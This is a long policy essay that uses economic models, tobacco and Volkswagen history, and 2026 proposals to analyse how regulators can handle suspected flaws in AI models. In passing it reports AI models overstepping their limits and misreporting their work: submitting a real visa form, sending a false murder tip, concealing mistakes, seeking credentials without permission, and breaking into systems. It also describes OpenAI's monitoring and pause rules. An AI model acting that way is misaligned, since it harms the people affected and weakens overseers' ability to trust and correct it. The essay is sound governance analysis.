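A hypothetical AI system is equally likely to be safe or flawed. In the first period, it is worth $10 million to society if safe and costs society $14 million if flawed, so the expected loss is $2 million. The second period is three times as long. Half the time the system proves safe and brings another $30 million, and half the time the regulator pays *k* million dollars to remove it. The expected total, in millions of dollars, is −2 + 15 − 0.5*k*, or 13 − 0.5*k*.

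| Cost of undoing (*k*) | What the regulator does if the system is flawed | Expected value of allowing it | Best decision at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Undoes it | 8 | Allow |
| 30 | Undoes it | −2 | Block |
| 50 | Leaves it running | −8 | Block |

The regulator should allow the system if undoing it costs less than 26, even though it expects a loss in the first period, because it will learn whether the system is flawed. Above 26, that information is not worth the expense. Above 42, it is useless, because the regulator would leave even a flawed system in place. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a longer second period or a wider spread of possible outcomes strengthens the case for allowing an activity, since there is more to gain from learning the outcome.

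The possibility of a later review can also do harm by deterring a firm whose activity would benefit society. Suppose a flawed system costs society only 6 in the first period and undoing it costs 10. The firm earns 1 in the first period and would earn 3 in the second, whether or not the system is flawed. It expects a profit of 4 without review but 1 + 1.5 − 5 = −2.5 with it, so it never launches, and society loses a system that would have been worth 8 on average even without review.

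In this situation the regulator does better if it commits not to reopen its decision. It would do better still to keep the review and pay the firm 5 whenever it orders a reversal. The firm then breaks even, and society gets 12 instead of 8. If the regulator can't pay, it could promise to reverse only the worst cases. Ottaviani and Wickelgren doubt that this promise would work, because outsiders can easily see whether a regulator has reversed a decision but not what standard it applied.

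A promise not to reopen a matter therefore makes sense only if the activity benefits society on average and the threat of review would stop the firm from going ahead. The second condition is unlikely to hold when the matter is a suspected danger in a leading AI model, because a developer racing to be first would probably launch anyway. The regulator would then have given up its power to stop a flawed system and gained nothing in return.

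The model supports running a system to learn about it only while the system is easy to withdraw. It does not justify keeping a system in public use if a contained test would reveal the same thing. The EU, California and New York do not require developers to get approval before releasing an AI model, so regulators there usually decide only after release, when the system is already harder to withdraw.

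### Does the evidence arrive soon?

In the model, the truth emerges after one period. If it instead takes two of the four periods in the first example, the expected value of allowing the system drops to 6 − 0.5*k*, and the regulator should allow it only if *k*, the loss from undoing it, is less than 12. If the truth takes three periods, the regulator should block the system even if *k* is zero. The same trade-off produced the four-month limit in the earlier example of a suspected flaw.

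Evidence often came slowly in 2026, and developers disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Supporters of cooperation respond by calling for a better system for collecting evidence. Hoefer argues that a shared factual record would make AI harms easier to deal with, and on 12 November Emil Michael told the Super Intelligence Force of progress on national standards for reporting incidents. Bommasani and colleagues would add monitoring after release. Monitoring is the stronger reply because a reporting standard cannot shorten the time it takes to detect an incident.

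### Does the harm stay small meanwhile?

The harm from reported incidents has mostly been small so far. One of Anthropic's models was meant to fill in a practice copy of a visa form, but when the copy failed to load, the model submitted the real form. The State Department processed none of the 20 applications. The Philadelphia police treated another model's false murder tip as spam and never sent it to investigators. Anthropic said these and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

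That description seems fair, but in the Philadelphia case Anthropic's safeguards let the tip through, and the police's own screening limited the harm. A record of small harms is weak evidence of what the next failure will do, particularly as models become more capable. Virkkunen said in October that the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now but could later include help with biological weapons. Although she begins with questions, she added that a company that considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, cash.ch reported.

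Some harms also cannot be undone. A developer that publishes an AI system's weights for anyone to download cannot get them back, which makes *k* very large in the model. Callander and Li endorse the economist Joshua Gans's advice that regulators be cautious about AI when its effects are irreversible and nobody can run a contained experiment.

Clayton answers that developers must repair damage as it occurs. He said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. Anthropic also restricted some of its models' internet access after the October cases. Repairing damage as it occurs suits a break-in, where the victim can fix the vulnerability afterwards, but it would not help with a biological weapon.

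### Can the regulator act afterwards, and will it?

Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, Ottaviani and Wickelgren's opening example, is a warning. The European Commission approved it in 2014 on the reasoning that matching the two services' user accounts would be very difficult. This was untrue, and the Commission later fined Facebook for supplying inaccurate information. The FTC also approved the deal, then sued six years later. By 2021 Facebook had begun to integrate the two services, which would make a breakup more expensive. A federal judge ruled against the FTC in November 2025.

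Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a firm able to influence the cost of undoing an activity will make that cost higher than is good for society. An AI developer could do the same by encouraging hospitals, banks and government offices to depend on its model. Withdrawing the model would then become harder each month, and a regulator could not easily prove a bad motive, because the developer might want those customers anyway.

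The Commission has the legal power to withdraw a model, and its capacity is growing. It added 38 people to the AI Office around the time its powers took effect, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Its planned test environments would also make it less dependent on what developers tell it. It has never tried to withdraw a popular model, so it is unknown whether it would.

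The American position is weaker because the government has its own motive to leave a flawed model running if withdrawing it might let a foreign rival get ahead. The Justice Department's new AI task force is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement, but also to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

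Supporters can reply that a threat may work without anyone carrying it out. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that a firm may behave better in the first period to avoid a later reversal, provided its profits are higher when the activity is better for society. They suggest that Facebook's limits on forwarding WhatsApp messages, which reduced misinformation, could be an example. But a developer has to believe the threat. The Super Intelligence Force declared in October that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs, but named no penalty for either, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*.

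## The view that disclosure and further study can buy delay

A penalty does no good if the regulator never reaches a decision, and a developer can prevent a decision without hiding anything, by supplying or promising evidence that persuades the regulator to wait when it would otherwise act. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) analyzes when this succeeds. Its main example is a drug company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to leave a product on the market. In the paper's model, a regulator can receive only honest test results and understand the firm's motives perfectly, yet end up no better off than if it had received no results.

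### A regulator that can wait and a firm that picks the tests

The regulator can take one irreversible action, such as withdrawing a product. Whether withdrawal is worthwhile depends on a public number, *X*, that changes over time and a fixed, hidden fact, θ. For example, *X* could be the monthly harm the product would do if it were flawed, which changes with the number of users. The hidden fact is whether the product is flawed (θ = 1) or sound (θ = 0). At the start, neither side knows θ, and both assign the same probability to a flaw.

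Withdrawing at a given moment is worth θ*X* − *I*, where *I* is the value given up by withdrawing. Only *I* differs between the firm and the regulator. It is larger for the firm, which loses its sales and suffers only part of the harm, so the firm always wants to withdraw later than the regulator does.

The firm can't pay the regulator or lie to it. The firm chooses which tests to run and when, and the results become public whatever they are. A test can be as noisy as the firm likes, but the regulator knows how noisy it is and adjusts its belief correctly. The firm can commit to finishing a test it has started, but not to running a particular test next year.

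### One test, chosen well

Suppose a regulator puts the chance of a flaw at 0.6. It acts if its estimate is above 0.5, and at exactly 0.5 it is indifferent and waits. Without further evidence, it acts at once.

The firm now offers a test that always clears a sound system and clears a flawed one two times in three. The test clears 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8 of all systems. Half of those are flawed (0.4 out of 0.8), so a pass lowers the regulator's estimate of the probability of a flaw to exactly 0.5, and it waits. The regulator was certain to act without the test, but now it has an 80 per cent chance of waiting, and the system is flawed in half of the cases where it waits.

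The table compares this test with the alternatives. Acting against a sound system and failing to act against a flawed one each count as a loss of 1.

| Test | Chance that the regulator waits | Chance of a flaw if it waits | Expected cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0.4 |
| Perfect | 40% | 0% | 0 |
| Clears two flawed systems in three | 80% | 50% | 0.4 |

The lenient test provides real evidence, because only flawed systems fail it and a pass makes a flaw less likely. But the regulator's losses from mistakes are exactly as large as before, because the firm has chosen the test so that a pass is only just enough to change the regulator's decision. A more lenient test would backfire on the firm, because the regulator would act even after a pass. For example, if the test passed three out of four flawed systems, the regulator would put the probability of a flaw at 0.53 after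 a pass, which is high enough for it to act.

In general, a regulator that starts at belief *p* and acts above *t* waits with probability at most (1 − *p*)/(1 − *t*). If other evidence had already raised its belief to 0.9 and its threshold were 0.5, the firm could secure at most a 20 per cent chance of waiting. This kind of persuasion works best when the regulator is only slightly inclined to act.

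### A second round

Suppose the system passed its first test and the regulator is waiting, with the probability of a flaw at 0.5. Three months later the system has more users, so a flaw would do more harm, and the regulator would now act at any probability above 0.4. The firm runs another test with the same error rate. A pass lowers the probability to exactly 0.4, so the regulator waits again. The regulator waits through both rounds two times in three, and 44 per cent of flawed systems pass both tests.

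A regulator that anticipates this strategy still cannot avoid the delay. Orlov and colleagues show this by reasoning backwards from the last of two rounds. In that round, a firm that always prefers waiting will pick a test that leaves the regulator no better off on average. The regulator therefore expects no benefit from the second test, and in the first round it considers only what public news might bring. The firm then needs to release only enough information to keep the regulator from acting in the first round. The same logic holds for any number of rounds.

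The firm would benefit if it could credibly promise an informative test in the second round, because the regulator would then have a reason to wait through the first. But once the second round comes, a strongly biased firm gains by breaking the promise, and the regulator knows this. The promise is believable only where their interests overlap, as when the harm could grow so large that the firm, too, would want to withdraw a flawed product. The firm will then want to know whether the product is flawed, so the regulator can expect it to run an informative test.

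### When the firm's promise is good

The full model has no final round, and *X* drifts up and down at random. Its results can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose a product is worth $10 million a month to society and the same to the firm. If flawed, it does *X* million dollars of harm a month, of which the firm bears a fifth. Because withdrawal is final and the harm may subside by itself, the regulator waits until expected harm is well above 10. With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, no trend in *X* and yearly swings of about 22 per cent, the paper's formula gives a threshold of 20. The regulator would therefore withdraw a product it knew to be flawed when *X* reached 20, while the firm would wait until *X* reached 100.

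The firm can credibly promise a decisive test at *X* = 100, because at that point it too wants the answer. Whether the regulator will wait that long depends on how likely it thinks a flaw is and how much its interests differ from the firm's.

| Firm's share of the harm | *X* at which the firm would withdraw a known flaw | Highest belief at which the regulator waits for the promised test |
|---|---|---|
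| All | 20 | 1.00 |
| Two thirds | 30 | 0.89 |
| Half | 40 | 0.75 |
| A fifth | 100 | 0.36 |

At beliefs below the limit in the last column, the firm says nothing until its preferred moment and then reveals everything. The regulator gains because it eventually learns the truth. Orlov and colleagues show that this range of beliefs is wider when the two sides' interests are closer and when the information is worth more. Greater swings in *X* also widen it, at least for a product that is harmless if sound, because the promised disclosure then tends to come sooner.

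Above the limit, the firm releases information in drops, which the paper calls "pipetting". When the firm bears a fifth of the harm and the regulator's belief is 0.5, the regulator would act at *X* = 40 if it heard nothing, so the firm stays silent until then. As *X* climbs from 40 to about 56, the firm releases a series of small results, each of which either exposes the flaw or lowers the regulator's belief just enough to keep it waiting. The flaw comes out during this period in 22 per cent of cases. Otherwise the belief falls to 0.36, the promise becomes good enough to wait for, and the firm releases nothing more until *X* reaches 100. In 28 per cent of all cases the product is flawed and stays on sale until then. On average the regulator does no better than if it had heard nothing and acted at 40, while the firm does strictly better.

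A firm that could bind itself would promise a decisive test instead of releasing information in drops. In this example the test would come at about *X* = 68, and the regulator would wait from 40 to 68 with no news. The firm prefers this to pipetting, and the regulator is again exactly as well off as without any information. Without a binding commitment the plan fails, because at 68 the firm would rather postpone the test and release another drop.

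Drug companies that cannot otherwise commit to a trial plan can do so by hiring a contract research organisation, an outside company that runs the trial as agreed. Orlov and colleagues expect such trials to be more informative on average than a firm's own, but to come considerably later. An outside tester therefore does not guard against delay if the firm writes the contract and picks the date. A regulator could remove the firm's advantage by setting the date itself.

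The model also suggests that outsiders should see different kinds of recall depending on how the firm discloses information. If the promise holds, the firm voluntarily withdraws a flawed drug once the decisive test is in. If the firm has been pipetting, or releasing information a little at a time, the FDA orders a recall after a bad result and the firm resists it. The paper offers only anecdotal support for this pattern, so it remains a theory.

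The result is different when the firm wants approval soon, for example to launch a product. It cannot profit from withholding information, because the regulator will wait for more. In equilibrium the firm discloses everything immediately, good and bad, and may end up worse off than if it had no way to disclose. The laws of the EU, California and New York mostly put AI developers in the opposite position, because they let a developer sell its model until somebody objects.

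### Timing as a tool of persuasion

Later models differ on how much the firm's inability to commit protects the regulator. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) studies a more general problem in which no public number moves at random. It relies on a proof that the sender can achieve as much without long-term commitment as with it. Some of the sender's best strategies begin with inconclusive "plot twists" that keep the decision-maker undecided. If real inquiries resemble this model more closely, a firm could secure a long delay without hiring anyone.

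A company that discloses every result can still influence a regulator by choosing when to end a study. *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) models a sender who can blur evidence as it arrives and decide when to stop collecting it. Under fairly general conditions, the sender does best by blurring nothing and relying on its choice of when to stop. Suppose a drug has a 30 per cent chance of working and a regulator will approve it once the evidence raises that chance to 50 per cent. A company that reveals every result and stops as soon as the chance reaches 50 per cent wins approval up to 60 per cent of the time. The model doesn't explain why a firm would want to prolong a study, because delay makes the sender in this model worse off.

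Reporting frequency can have a similar effect. *Strategic Persuasion Through Information Timeliness* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) considers a sender that always tells the truth but reports good conditions more often than bad ones. Suppose good conditions turn bad at a rate of twice a month and bad ones recover at a rate of once a month, so that conditions are good a third of the time. The sender gives ten updates a month in good conditions and one a month in bad. An audience that relies on the latest update will believe conditions are good 61 per cent of the time, and will be right no more often than if it had always assumed they were bad. Gundogan and Bastopcu acknowledge that this audience is naive. A more sophisticated one would treat silence as a bad sign, and a regulator should do the same when a developer's monthly updates stop.

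### How firms have stretched inquiries

The tobacco industry used several of the recognisable tactics for delay. These tactics are cruder than giving a regulator a test with a stated error rate and an explanation of the firm's motives, which no real firm does.

In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the large American cigarette companies promised in newspaper advertisements to fund research into smoking and health. The body they set up, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, funded real science for more than four decades. Much of that work examined the biology of disease rather than whether cigarettes caused it. Judge Gladys Kessler, who ruled against the companies in a federal racketeering case in 2006, found that they had used the programme to keep claiming that the link between smoking and disease was still an open question.

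Demands for more proof worked even on people who already had strong evidence. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A year later a cancer doctor told Congress, "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reprints his statement beside recent statements about AI. It also quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay and later broke with the company. Green wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

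Cigarettes are also an example of the narrow test. From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission measured tar with a machine that took puffs of a fixed size. People who smoked "light" brands drew harder or covered the ventilation holes in the filter, so they inhaled much more tar than the machine recorded. The readings were accurate, but smokers could learn little from them about their own risk. Kessler found that the companies knew this while they promoted the brands as less harmful.

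In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that nicotine was not addictive. Part of their argument was that it did not intoxicate people and so fell outside the classic meaning of addiction. Data could not settle this dispute over definitions, because the two sides agreed on much of how smokers behaved and differed over whether to call it addiction.

Volkswagen gave regulators partial answers, each specific enough to need checking, and the checking took about 16 months. In May 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that the company's diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, Volkswagen spent the following year attributing the gap to technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars in December 2014, and regulators then had to run tests to find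 out that the recall had achieved little. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its software cheated the test, after regulators made clear that they would not certify its next year's diesels.

Sending excess documents to cause delay is the hardest tactic to prove, because a broad demand naturally produces a large reply. In Minnesota's lawsuit against the tobacco companies in the 1990s, the companies handed over tens of millions of pages, and the state had to go to court to get the companies' computer indexes of those pages. Resisting the release of an existing index is better evidence of a wish to delay than the volume of documents alone.

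Only some of these examples are strictly cases of persuading others to wait. The research council is the clearest one, because the companies chose which questions to study. Volkswagen instead lied, and the tobacco companies also concealed what their own scientists had told them.

### Is the demand for evidence a delaying tactic?

Casper and colleagues apply this history to AI. They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that a regulator that demands too much of it before acting will neglect some risks and find it harder to learn about them. They respond to, among others, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024 and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted no new rules until researchers understood what risks AI adds beyond those of existing computer systems.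 Casper and colleagues warn against treating such people as a single camp or assuming bad faith.

Their main objection is that the available evidence is skewed. Developers choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the product and never published an account of what had gone wrong. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and researchers study what they can measure. A clean record may be weak evidence of safety, since the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. The companies that regulation would affect also produce much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

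Some evidence is never created. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer may later read such an email to a jury. An engineer who follows this advice leaves no record for a regulator to request. Orlov and colleagues call the same habit in testing "strategic ignorance".

Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They argue that ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to hurry with rules that produce information. They list 15 such measures, including registration of models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They answer the objection that these would burden developers by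 saying that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this. Others fear that the information would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, which is the purpose of collecting it.

They are harshest about a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 others, which asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. They call its milestones too vague to use and complain that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, cites their paper when he grants that the industry has "clear self-interests" in AI policy. He thinks the conference could manage the problem much as it already handles reviewers' conflicts of interest.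 That approach suits a scientific panel, whose members can step aside, but is less useful to a regulator whose only source of information is the company with the conflict.

The two sides have moved close together on the larger question, and almost everyone in this argument now wants rules that produce information. In Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence-based approach to AI policy*, Bommasani explains that his call for policies that produce evidence is meant to stop a lack of evidence from paralysing lawmakers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience as evidence, so that a government need not wait for harm to occur.

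The parallel with the tobacco and fossil fuel debates is weaker than it looks. Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess which quotations come from those debates and which from the debate about AI. Guessing is difficult, but honest and dishonest sceptics use the same words, and people also asked for more evidence about dangers that turned out to be imaginary. RCA's warnings about FM radio show that an established firm can profit from raising alarm as well as from raising doubt.

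The measures that Casper and colleagues recommend also fall short of what a regulator needs when it suspects a flaw in a model. It may need to make the developer restrict the model, but that is substantive regulation, which they concede uncertainty may justify postponing. Their 15 measures would give the regulator more information without establishing when it should stop asking for more. In the theoretical model of persuasion to wait, a strongly biased firm still gets its delay even though it must disclose everything. Of the 15, outside risk assessment goes furthest towards solving this problem, provided that the developer doesn't choose the assessor, the questions or the date.

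### What the model leaves out

Orlov and colleagues consider only one firm. With several firms, a rival's tests might expose a flaw that they all share, and then no single firm could control the flow of information. Their regulator also cannot impose penalties. Their appendix shows that a regulator able to pay the firm a bonus for withdrawing would choose not to, but a fine for slow or evasive testing, which the EU can impose, is a different instrument.

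The model assumes that the firm cannot conceal information, which is too optimistic given the Volkswagen case. It also assumes a regulator that can judge how reliable a test is. In the test-design example, the regulator knows that the test misses two flawed systems in three. If it wrongly believed that the test missed only one in ten, a pass would lower its estimate of the probability that the system is flawed to 0.13, when the correct figure was still 0.5. A regulator that misjudges a test can do worse than one that never saw it. Because tests of AI models predict real behaviour so poorly, such misjudgement is probably a more serious danger than concealment.

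In an extension, the firm secretly knows about the flaw from the beginning. The results still hold as long as the regulator infers nothing from the firm's choice of test. A firm that knows its product is dangerous then proposes the same studies as one that knows its product is safe, so the proposal does not reveal what the firm knows.

The assumption of a single irreversible decision matters most for AI. The regulator has reason to wait partly because withdrawal is final. A restriction that the regulator can lift next month does much less harm if imposed by mistake, so a firm's offer of disclosure or further study gives the regulator less reason to wait.

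### Suspected, so far

Public accounts of the 2026 incidents show that AI developers were sometimes slow, but not that any developer postponed mitigation because it stood to gain. Strategic delay could explain OpenAI's late notice of the Medicare break-in, but confusion, overwork and cautious lawyers could explain it equally well. OpenAI's prompt report of the Hugging Face attack to the European Commission is evidence against strategic delay, since silence might have given it weeks.

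Orlov and colleagues suggest that a regulator treat a run of inconclusive tests as a warning sign. The exchanges reported from Brussels cannot yet be checked for that pattern, because they consist of questions and replies and include no series of studies that a developer proposed.

Proof of motive would have to come from a company's internal documents, such as a message weighing the launch date against the fix, or a plan for a study that someone valued because it would take a long time. Lawsuits exposed such documents from the tobacco industry, some of them forty years after the events. If similar documents exist at OpenAI and Anthropic, the FTC's subpoenas to the two companies may uncover them much sooner.

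## The view that deadlines and outside investigators should set the pace

A regulator can limit delay without proving why a developer is slow. A deadline applies to careful and evasive developers alike, and a developer cannot choose a slow study if someone else chooses the studies. People who favour such rules accept that developers will remain the main source of evidence, but do not want them to control when it arrives or whether the danger continues in the meantime.

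### Proposals from the autumn of 2026

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026), written by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, starts from how the year's incidents came to light. The public heard about them from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that AI agents had broken into and the developers themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below their state's threshold. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU law does not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with each other.

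Kara therefore wants compulsory reports to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Serious cases would go to independent investigators. For investigators to do their work, developers would have to preserve specified data, and there would have to be more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Developers would also have to plan repairs, with a later check that they had made them. Finally, Kara suggests trying out legal protection for firms that report early and candidly.

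*Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advises California on carrying out SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma": early rules may entrench bad policy, and late ones may leave society exposed. Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues would trust developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and would have public bodies check it. They say California must strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They value SB 53 largely as a source of evidence for later laws, which puts them close to those who want to learn first.

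Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, doubts that California can verify compliance with SB 53. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law contains no systematic way to do so, so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its Attorney General's suspicions. In October 2026 the group proposed that major developers disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to build new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). The proposal is meant to give federal officials a closer view of that work while Clayton's task force settles how the government will deal with developers, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

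The most demanding proposal about timing came from a developer, OpenAI. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does.) Ideally the document would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities are harder to predict in AI than in aviation or nuclear power. Earlier that month, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, had asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

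A regulator could save time in seven ways, several of which appear in these proposals or in older ones.

### The same questions to everyone at once

When a regulator questions developers one after another, the waiting times add up. In the earlier example of a suspected flaw, waiting costs $5 million a month in expected harm and is worthwhile for at most four months. If four developers each take a month to reply, questioning them in turn uses up all four months before anyone has run a test, whereas questioning them all at once takes one month.

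Common wording also saves time, because the regulator's staff do not have to reconcile answers about different things. For example, Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development, by the company's own definition. In the same week OpenAI described six previously unreported incidents in which its models had done things such as concealing mistakes or seeking credentials without permission, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. These disclosures do not show which company relies more on its own models or which has more trouble with them. The October proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would put the question about self-built AI to all the major developers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has drafted a single standard for reporting the risks of internal use that would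 serve under the California, New York and EU rules, according to its *Scaling Securely*.

The European Commission came close to this design with its safety questions in August, but its November questions about incidents went only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

A shared deadline does not guarantee that every developer meets it. In the earlier example, four developers had only a 41 per cent chance of all replying within a month. If the regulator may proceed once three have replied, the chance that it can do so within the month is 82 per cent. But the rule must then state what the regulator will assume about the missing reply. If the regulator assumes nothing, the developer with the worst results has a good reason not to reply.

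A regulator that asks every company the same questions will also miss whatever is specific to one of them. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) suggest in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the government regularly interview employees at the leading developers, as inspectors already do in nuclear security and aviation. These interviews could follow the common questions without delaying them.

### Tests run together

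Suppose the regulator needs the results of all three of the following tests before it can decide. The first checks whether the flaw appears in every developer's models, the second checks whether existing safeguards stop it, and the third measures how often ordinary use triggers it. Each test takes three months.

If the developers run the tests one after another, the regulator gets the answer after nine months. The expected cost is then 5 × 9 + 20 = $65 million, compared with $40 million for acting immediately, so the regulator should act without testing. If the developers run the tests at the same time, the regulator gets the same answer after three months and the expected cost is 5 × 3 + 20 = $35 million, so the tests are worth doing even though only the schedule has changed.

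A developer can reasonably argue for running the tests one at a time, since the first might make the other two unnecessary. Suppose there is an even chance of that, and otherwise the other two are run together. The average wait is then 4.5 months instead of three months, which adds $7.5 million of expected harm and saves one test on average. Running the tests one at a time is better than running all three together only if a test costs more than $7.5 million. Even then, waiting 4.5 months is already worse than acting immediately.

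Tests that need the same engineers or the same secure computers cannot all start at once. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused much of its research computing and began moving it into better-protected environments. In August many jobs were still waiting for that move, although safety work had priority, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A regulator told that tests must run one at a time should ask which resource they compete for and whether an outside laboratory could supply it.

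### A short report first

Splitting the report in two, as the EU's Code of Practice does, lets developers report sooner because the explanation can follow later. One objection is that a report written in two days will be shallow and often wrong about the cause.

An early report can be brief and still useful if it covers only facts the developer has on the first day: which model was involved, what it did, whom it affected, whether it has stopped and who was running it. In the summer of 2026, the most valuable of these would have been who was running the model. Four developers would each have named Irregular as the company running the tests, and an official comparing the four reports could have spotted the connection before any developer had worked out the cause. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, would start even earlier, with developers sharing the warning signs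 of a dangerous ability as soon as they identify them.

A low bar for reporting produces many reports. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a proposal from IAPS, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) warn that vague definitions will lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability, and others to hold back for fear that a report falls outside the law's protection. They point to the trouble that the CyberTipline, the American hotline for child sexual abuse material, has had in managing its reports. Kara's near misses would add more reports, but they are worth having because a near miss can expose a new risk before anyone is hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents for reporting purposes.

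The regulator can keep the volume manageable by requiring a full report only when the short one looks serious. That requires a way to sort the short reports, and the Carnegie paper lists the method of sorting incident reports among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. The full report also needs its own deadline. Otherwise a developer can satisfy the regulator with a brief notice in the first week and then take as long as it likes to provide the information that would justify mitigation.

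### Restrictions that apply until the developer removes the doubt

A model usually stays in use while people investigate it. The regulator can instead impose an interim mitigation that stays in place until the developer shows it is unnecessary.

OpenAI adopted a version of this rule internally after the Hugging Face attack. Automated monitors watch its most capable models during training and tests that involve tools, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

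The September guidelines extend the idea to whole training runs. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes the procedure in a Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The team writes a safety case, and a colleague looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and a new weakness that might invalidate the safety case triggers a plan to pause every affected run. By November OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from there to customers, and it acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

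Such a rule makes the developer bear more of the loss from a long investigation. In the running example the developer bears a fifth of the harm, so it would rather wait for any test shorter than 20 months. A restriction that halves the harm and costs the developer $2 million a month in lost sales raises its expected cost of waiting *T* months from *T* + 20 to 2.5*T* + 20, and its limit falls from 20 months to eight. Society's limit rises from 4 months to 4.4, because the harm avoided is worth a little more than the lost sales. The gap between the two limits shrinks from 16 months to less than four, and nobody has to establish the developer's motives.

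This approach will produce false alarms, but many can be tolerated if each pause is brief. A pause that costs $100,000 and prevents $5 million of harm when the alarm is real pays for itself as long as at least one alarm in 50 is real. False alarms are harder to justify when a restriction lasts for months. Such a restriction could also penalize the developer that checks its models most carefully, since a firm that never checks raises no alarms. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, require that any policy not systematically disadvantage the more cautious laboratories. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for the industry, would address this problem by having all frontier developers pause certain work when tests reveal a sufficiently dangerous ability. A joint pause is also the natural response to a flaw the developers may share.

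OpenAI's arrangement has a weakness as a model for regulation, because the company's own staff decide whether an alarm is false and its own executives hold the vetoes. Its guidelines would give auditors enough access to check a safety case, but not the power to stop a run. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticises the company, was unsure that the guidelines would be enough but thought them "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI carried them out (Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

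### Who may end the research

Once a restriction is in force, the risk is that the regulator, not the developer, will prolong study indefinitely. The developer now wants a decision, but the regulator doesn't pay for the research and can always ask for more.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, analyse this situation. A firm wants approval for a product whether or not it is safe. It pays for research by the month, and the results are public. Each result moves the estimated chance that the product is safe up or down. The firm gives up if the estimate falls so low that further research no longer seems worth the money. What happens at the top depends on who may declare the research finished, and Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements:

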